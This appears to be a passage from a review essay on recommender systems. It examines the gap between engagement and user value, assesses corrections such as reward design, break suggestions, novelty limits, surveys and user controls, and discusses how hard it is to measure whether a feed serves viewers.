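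By late November, the average American user was spending nearly 40% more time on X than at the start of the year. Most of the rise came from around July onward. The number of daily users stayed fairly flat until November, when it grew by about 8%. Time spent on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok in the United States hardly changed, and time on Reddit fell by about 10%. Outside the United States, time on X also rose more than time on the other platforms, though slightly less than it did in the United States.

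Sternstein didn't measure satisfaction. The newsletter discusses the World Cup, tensions abroad and the American midterm elections as possible causes, but says that none of them alone fits the timing and that the data may be faulty. It doesn't consider a change in the feed itself, although X published a new version of its ranking code in May. Even if the feed was responsible, the extra time could mean that people found more to enjoy, more to argue with, or more to scroll past before reaching something good. Bored viewers in the laboratory skipped through more videos, so activity can rise while enjoyment falls. Spider's Web similarly objects that time on the service isn't evidence that users are content.

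### Asking people about viewing they didn't want

Surveys can capture parts of users' experience that logs don't record. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about their use of shopping and video services. They define hesitation as being unsure whether one is interested in something and having to think about it. Users show tolerance when they start watching something out of curiosity, realise they aren't interested and carry on anyway. A typical recommender records both as successful clicks.

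Zou and colleagues described situations, such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video, and asked people whether these were familiar, rather than asking directly whether they had "tolerated" a recommendation. Nearly everyone recognised hesitation. Many also reported tolerance, and connected it with wasted time, frustration and less trust in the service.

This is direct evidence of a gap between engagement and value, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. If everyone sat through one unwanted video in every hundred, 100% of survey respondents could report tolerance even though 99% of viewing was welcome. Tolerance can also occur without a change in taste, as when a misleading thumbnail leads someone to watch a bad video on their first day with the app.

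In logs from a shopping service and a short-video service, people who showed more signs of tolerance, such as watching many videos only briefly, tended to become less active. Unwanted viewing may drive people away, but people who are already losing interest in a service may also browse it half-heartedly, which would produce the same correlation. In a field test, more people came back the next day when the system stopped treating these signals as ordinary interest, which gives some support to the first explanation.

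Simply Psychology's *How ADHD Symptoms Fuel Compulsive Short-Video Scrolling* reports on a study of 563 adults in which symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) predicted problematic use of short videos. People with strong symptoms of inattention mostly scrolled to relieve a chronic tendency to get bored, and those with more hyperactivity and impulsivity scrolled to cope with distress. For such viewers, time spent watching may depend more on how much they need relief than on how good the videos are. The association doesn't establish that the feed caused the boredom or the distress.

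Self-reports also have weaknesses. People forget, and the comics readers in the laboratory were often wrong about which comics they had enjoyed half an hour earlier. People may also give the answer that sounds better, for example by understating how many angry tweets they want. Viewers who feel regret the next morning may regret the lost sleep rather than the videos.

Researchers can reduce memory errors by asking people about particular sessions soon after they happen. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) combines reports of regret about individual sessions with data from people's phones and smartwatches, across 12 social media and video apps. Collecting this much detail limits the sample size. The study had 21 participants, mostly undergraduates, which is enough to try out a method but too few to estimate how common regret is.

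### Which studies observe a change in taste

To observe a preference shift, researchers have to track a person's response to the same kind of content over time. To show a gap between engagement and value, they have to measure value separately from engagement. Few of these studies do either fully, and none does both.

| Study | Change in response to similar content | Value, apart from engagement |
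|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, Last.fm | Yes, inferred from repeat plays | Not measured |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Changes in listening, which mostly faded | Not measured |
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Not measured | Partly, through ratings |
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter | Not measured | Yes, what people say they want |
| Sternstein, X | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zou and colleagues, surveys | Not measured | Yes, reports of unwanted viewing |

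Of the evidence here, only the Last.fm records show people's interest fading and returning, but they don't show whether anyone kept listening to music they no longer enjoyed. The Twitter audit and the surveys do show engagement without value, but not whether habituation or boredom caused it. To test whether they do, a service would have to randomly vary how often it repeats a kind of content, ask people during that time how much they are enjoying it, and ask again after a rest.

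## Proposed corrections and how far each has been tested

Each proposed correction addresses only some causes of the gap. For instance, optimizing for a longer horizon can stop a service from wearing out its viewers' interest, but it doesn't help if the service counts unwanted watching as a success. The evidence for these corrections ranges from a month-long trial on a live service to a proof with no supporting data.

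### Rewarding return visits

A viewer who has had enough may go on clicking tonight and stay away tomorrow. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, describe FeedRec, a system for shopping feeds whose reward includes the next visit:

reward = w₁ × clicks + w₂ × further scrolling + w₃ × β ÷ (time until the next visit)

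The *w*'s are weights, and β sets the scale of the last term. The formula assumes that satisfied people come back sooner. FeedRec uses one neural network to estimate the total future reward from each recommendation and another to simulate shoppers, so that real shoppers aren't exposed to its early mistakes. It produced more long-term engagement than existing methods on synthetic data and on a large set of e-commerce records.

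Dividing by the time until the next visit gives the most weight to people who already check constantly, and their visits seem most likely to be habit. If β is 1 and time is in days, bringing someone back after one week instead of two adds 0.07 to the last term. Getting someone who checks the app every two hours to check it every hour adds 12, or 168 times as much. The scrolling term has a similar weakness, because bored people in the laboratory skipped through more videos than interested people did.

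Xue, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, avoid writing a formula for the reward. Instead, a "teacher", who may be a person or a program, compares two records of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to every recommendation so that the totals predict the teacher's choices:

chance of preferring record 1 = e^(total for record 1) ÷ [e^(total for record 1) + e^(total for record 2)]

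With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance is 73%. The recommender then trains on these learned rewards.

The "human preferences" in PrefRec's full title come from a teacher, not from the viewers. The teacher prefers records in which someone visits more and more often, on the reasoning that this person must be satisfied. PrefRec beat earlier methods on three tasks, all of which measured long-term engagement.

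PrefRec's teacher would be wrong about some participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Participants valued the tool for limiting their own use, but the teacher would give lower scores to the records of those who cut back with it. Paying participants to use the apps less also reduced their use after the payments ended, so how often people return depends partly on how often they came before, regardless of the feed's quality.

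The method doesn't require this rule. A service could instead show viewers summaries of two of their own weeks, ask which they would rather repeat, and train the reward on their answers.

Netflix's recent ranker rewards wider exploration of the catalogue as well as return visits. This helps because someone who opens the app every night to rewatch the same comedy would score well on returning but badly on exploring. Exploration still doesn't show whether viewers enjoyed what they found. Optimizing over a longer horizon also strengthens the incentive to steer viewers. Penalties for changing viewers' preferences are meant to offset that incentive.

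### Suggesting breaks

Most large platforms let users set reminders to take a break, but users have to choose the timing. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) propose that the service should learn how often to suggest a break. Their model tracks the rate at which a user asks for recommendations and the user's interest, which lies between 0 and 1.

change in rate = rate × [β × interest × (1 − p) − α]

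change in interest = interest × [γ × (1 − interest) − δ × rate × (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the share of requests that the service answers with a suggested break instead of an item. Good recommendations raise the rate with strength β, and it falls at speed α without them. Interest recovers at speed γ, and watching uses it up at speed δ.

Ecologists use equations like these to model predators and prey. Foxes multiply while rabbits are plentiful, then starve when they have eaten too many. Similarly, use of a service grows while interest is high and drops some time after interest has run out, so a service that watches only its engagement figures will notice the loss of interest late.

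The swings die down eventually, and both quantities settle where neither is changing:

interest = α ÷ [β × (1 − p)]

rate = (γ ÷ δ) × (1 − interest) ÷ (1 − p)

Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the rate is highest when *p* is 1 − 2α/β, or when *p* is zero if that number is negative. Putting 1 − 2α/β into the equation for interest gives one half. So under this rule, the system suggests breaks only to people whose interest would otherwise settle below half its maximum.

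The table shows an invented case in which α/β is 0.25 and γ/δ is 10. Its last column relies on an assumption that isn't in the model, namely that enjoyment of an item is proportional to interest.

| Requests answered with a break | Requests | Items watched | Interest | Total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
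| 70% | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 1.4 |

At the best setting, requests rise by a third, but the viewer watches a third fewer items because half of the requests now lead to a break. Saig and Rosenfeld count requests as engagement. A service paid for each item watched would earn less by following their advice, although the viewer would get more total enjoyment from fewer items.

Under the added assumption, the setting that maximises requests always maximises enjoyment too, because only interest brings people back in this model. If habit also brought them back, requests could stay high while interest was close to zero, and the service would have no reason to suggest a break. Breaks therefore correct a short horizon only where return visits reflect interest.

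To find the best break rate for each person, the service first tries a few rates on small groups. It uses the results to predict how each person would respond to those rates, fits the curve for the settled rate to the predictions, and chooses the break rate at the curve's peak.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested this on simulated users, whose tastes they based on a million film ratings from the website MovieLens. The users' behavior followed a step-by-step version of the same equations. Engagement was 5.98% higher than with no breaks, or 6.35% higher when the system revised its plan early on using new ratings. A simpler rule, which suggests a break whenever use passes a threshold, did much worse even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. With a slightly lower threshold, it did worse than no breaks.

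The gains show that the method can find good break rates if people behave roughly as the model assumes. It was least reliable for people who seemed to need a break at more than 30% of requests, because the trial rates went no higher than 15% and the system had to extrapolate. The simulation also did not test whether real people would take the breaks, and the massage experiments suggest that viewers may well dismiss a break that would do them good.

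### Variety, and how much is enough

A varied feed lets interest in one subject recover while the viewer watches something else. The comics experiment only partly supported rotating subjects in this way. Deliberately recommending novel items has done better in live use, where recommendations using Li and Tuzhilin's curiosity score raised engagement over a month.

Even useful noise becomes harmful in large amounts, so a service needs to limit it. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define a viewer's limit as the point where more exploration brings them no further benefit. They looked for this point in film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm. They used four standard recommenders to produce lists for each person at successive points in that person's history. They then sorted the lists by how evenly they covered different kinds of content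 and checked how often a list included the item the person chose next.

On Last.fm, one recommender did steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while another improved at first and then levelled off. Performance changed less with variety for films. In both datasets, people with short histories reached their limit earlier, and Ayiku and colleagues conclude that services should adjust the amount of novelty to each person.

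But the people in these records never saw the lists. A list that covers many genres has less room for the genre someone was about to choose, so it will tend to miss that choice more often, even if the person would have enjoyed the alternatives. Even if the test shows that varied lists are worse at predicting past choices, it doesn't establish that viewers have had enough variety.

Chance may also explain part of the finding about short histories. Ayiku and colleagues put a person's limit at the first step up in variety that brings no improvement. If variety makes no difference to someone and their results at each level differ only by luck, there is a 50% chance that the first step will show a fall, and a five-in-six chance that at least one of the first two steps will. People with short histories have noisier results, so they would tend to show a chance fall sooner even if variety helped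 everyone equally.

A service that gave newcomers less novelty on this evidence could lose a lot, because it has the least information about them and they have the longest time to benefit from anything it discovers. Newcomers may be less patient with unfamiliar material, but testing this would take a live trial that randomly varied how much of it they saw and followed them for months.

### Asking viewers

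Surveys are meant to improve the measure of success, whereas longer horizons, breaks and variety can all leave it unchanged. A service asks a small sample of viewers whether something was worth watching, trains a model to predict the answer from their behaviour, and adds the predicted answer to the ranking score for everyone. Facebook does this with its "worth your time" question, and YouTube uses viewers' ratings to learn about satisfaction.

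The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. In an invented example, 1,000 people watch a clip and 400 of them are glad they did. One in ten of the glad viewers answers the survey, compared with one in fifty of the others. The service receives 40 positive answers and 12 negative ones, so it estimates satisfaction at 77% when the true figure is 40%.

That alone wouldn't make a ranking wrong. Suppose a documentary also has 1,000 viewers, of whom 600 are glad. If its viewers answered at the same rates as the clip's, it would score 88% and correctly rank above the clip. But if glad and other viewers of the documentary both answer at a rate of one in 25, it scores an accurate 60% and ranks below the clip. Response bias distorts rankings most when it differs between kinds of content, as it might if satisfied viewers close the app after a documentary but stay to answer questions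 after a clip.

If a service knew the true response rates, it could correct the scores by weighting each answer by the number of people it represents. It can't observe those rates, because people who ignore the survey don't reveal whether they were glad. Adjusting for things it does know, such as age or time watched, helps only to the extent that they explain who answers. Paying a randomly chosen group to answer every question would be more reliable, though paid viewers may watch more attentively than others.

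Surveys also have to account for how tastes change. If the model that predicts survey answers doesn't take into account what someone has just watched, it will predict the same answer for the twentieth cookery video as for the first. Even if it does, questions about single videos can miss regret about the whole session, because a person might honestly call each of ten clips worthwhile and still regret the hour. Asking about the whole session the next morning would come closer to measuring value on reflection, but the answer would be harder to trace to any single recommendation.

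Neither Netflix's 60-day experiment nor the Twitter audit settles how well viewers' opinions work as a target. Netflix changed many other things along with the weight on ratings, so the rise in thumbs-up may have had other causes. In the Twitter audit, researchers made the feed based on what people said they valued by reordering tweets they had already collected, and nobody used it from day to day.

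### Telling the feed what to show

Surveys limit users to questions the service chooses. In October 2026, Meta began letting Facebook users add or remove interests on their own initiative by typing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The system starts from a list of interests it has inferred from their activity. A topic that a user adds gets extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*).

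Such instructions could correct a system's misreading of a viewer much faster than new behaviour would. But Trattner points out that Meta combines them with its existing signals, and asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the person does next. A viewer might ask for fewer disaster videos and then watch one because it shows their own town. If the system treats the request as one more signal, the viewer can't know how many of these videos they can watch before the request stops having an effect.

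How long a request to see less of something should last depends on why the person made it. Someone who is tired of cookery videos may want them back in two weeks, so the request should fade. Someone trying to give up gambling wants betting tips to stay away, especially when they are tempted to click on them. A "not interested" button doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the service still has to guess whether the person is sated or has a lasting dislike, as it does with a log of clicks.

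Trattner therefore wants people to be able to choose between seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion should last for its stated time unless the person deliberately changes it, while a request to see less could adapt to behaviour. Trattner also thinks platforms should explain what will appear in the topic's place. Existing tools fall short of this. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Instagram starts learning from behaviour again after a reset, so a person whose impulses shaped the old feed may soon recreate it.

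European rules partly address the problem. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must also offer a recommendation option that doesn't use profiling. Voluntary guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors go further by recommending permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects.

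Trattner suggests checking whether controls work by testing whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because people are most likely to press "show less" after seeing an unusually large amount of something, and the amount would probably have fallen anyway. A service could account for this by delaying the button's effect for a small random group of the people who press it and comparing them with the rest. This would show whether the control works as described, but not whether people are better off with it. Trattner also acknowledges that controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

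Combining users' instructions with their behaviour is hard even for developers who want to do it well. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that has emailed personalised news to subscribers since January 2025. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. The system ranks articles separately by these ratings and by past clicks, and the newsletter draws on both lists.

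Higley and colleagues couldn't find news research that used readers' declared interests in this way, and they say that deciding how to blend those interests with clicks "is not straightforward". Few standard tests on past data measure whether recommendations match what people asked for. The team has relied largely on looking at the results and judging whether they seem right, which it calls "taste-testing", but it isn't fully satisfied with this method.

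### What it costs to train a feed

People can also influence a feed without using any settings, by refusing items they don't want more of. Shirali works out when this is worth the effort for someone whose reflective side decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. In this model, the service maximizes viewing time.

Suppose a tempting clip holds a viewer for ten minutes and gives them 4 units of value, while a documentary holds them for four minutes and gives them 5. The service will favor documentaries only if the viewer opens fewer than 40% of the clips, because clips then average less than four minutes of viewing. Each time the viewer refuses a clip, they lose the 4 units they would have got from watching it.

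Over five recommendations, opening every clip is worth 5 × 4 = 20. If one refusal is enough to convince the service, refusing the first clip and then watching four documentaries is worth 4 × 5 = 20 as well. So training the feed pays only for someone who looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, when other viewers' behaviour favours the clips, the viewer's horizon must be longer than:

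value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the clip were worth 4.9, the threshold would be 50 recommendations. Viewers who don't look that far ahead will open every clip, and the service will keep offering clips.

Shirali proves that a signal requiring a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, lowers the threshold. If the effort of the click is set at 0.1 in the original example, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. Because the click shows what the viewer wants, the viewer can still open some of the clips on offer without misleading the service.

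The proof assumes that people know what each item is worth to them, that the service can identify their strategy, and that their interests stay fixed for the session. Satiation breaks the last assumption and makes training the feed less worthwhile. Someone who tires of clips for only three recommendations would gain 10 by refusing the first and 12 by putting up with all three. If they refused, they might also have to retrain the feed once they wanted clips again. A service that predicts satiation would be more useful for passing boredom than one that waits for instructions.

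### The problem of measurement

An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender has objected that talk of aligning these systems with users' interests means little without a way to measure alignment, because nobody can tell whether a change is progress. People would certainly prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to random ones, so by that standard the systems are already aligned. The engineer adds that few members rate anything, and that it would be unclear what to conclude if following people's stated wishes made more of them cancel.

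The tests of the corrections support this to some extent. They use quite different measures, most of which could rise without benefiting the viewer.

| Correction | Test | Measure of success | What could raise it without helping the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeedRec | Synthetic data and shopping records | Clicks, scrolling and return visits | Checking out of habit |
| PrefRec | Three engagement tasks | Items per visit and frequency of visits | A growing habit |
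| Suggested breaks | Simulated users | Requests for recommendations | Habitual requests |
| Curiosity score | Live trial for a month | Clicks, completed views and viewing time | Watching to the end out of inertia |
| Limits on novelty | Past records | Whether the list included the next choice | Listing what the person would have found anyway |
| Topic ratings in POPROX | Live newsletter | The builders' own judgement | Builders whose tastes differ from their readers' |
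| Costly signal | Proof | Value to the viewer | Nothing, because the model defines the value |

A service can compare two feeds without defining value, though the engineer is right that a system can't maximise something nobody has defined. In the Twitter audit, people answered the same question about tweets from two sources, and their answers were enough to show that they didn't prefer the algorithm's political tweets. A service could repeat that question after each change to find out whether it was improving on that point.

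Preferring a feed to random recommendations is also a low standard. A more demanding one is whether people are better off with the recommender than without it. Someone who turns recommendations off because they keep watching longer than they meant to has judged that they are better off without them. A service could look for other people who feel this way by switching recommendations off for a random group and asking whether they want them back.

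The engineer also argues that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it does well by giving people what they are willing to pay for. This makes its incentives better than those of a service that sells attention by the minute. But a renewal shows only that the member expects the service to be worth at least its price, or hasn't got round to cancelling. In the two-selves model, a service can keep viewers who get almost no value from their visits.

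Cancellations are harder to interpret when the feed follows viewers' stated wishes. People may have asked for documentaries they didn't really want to watch, and left because the feed was dull. Or the feed may have helped them watch as little as they intended, until the subscription was no longer worth the money. The cancellations look the same in either case, but the company could ask people a month or two after they left whether they missed the service and which version of the feed they would want if they came back.
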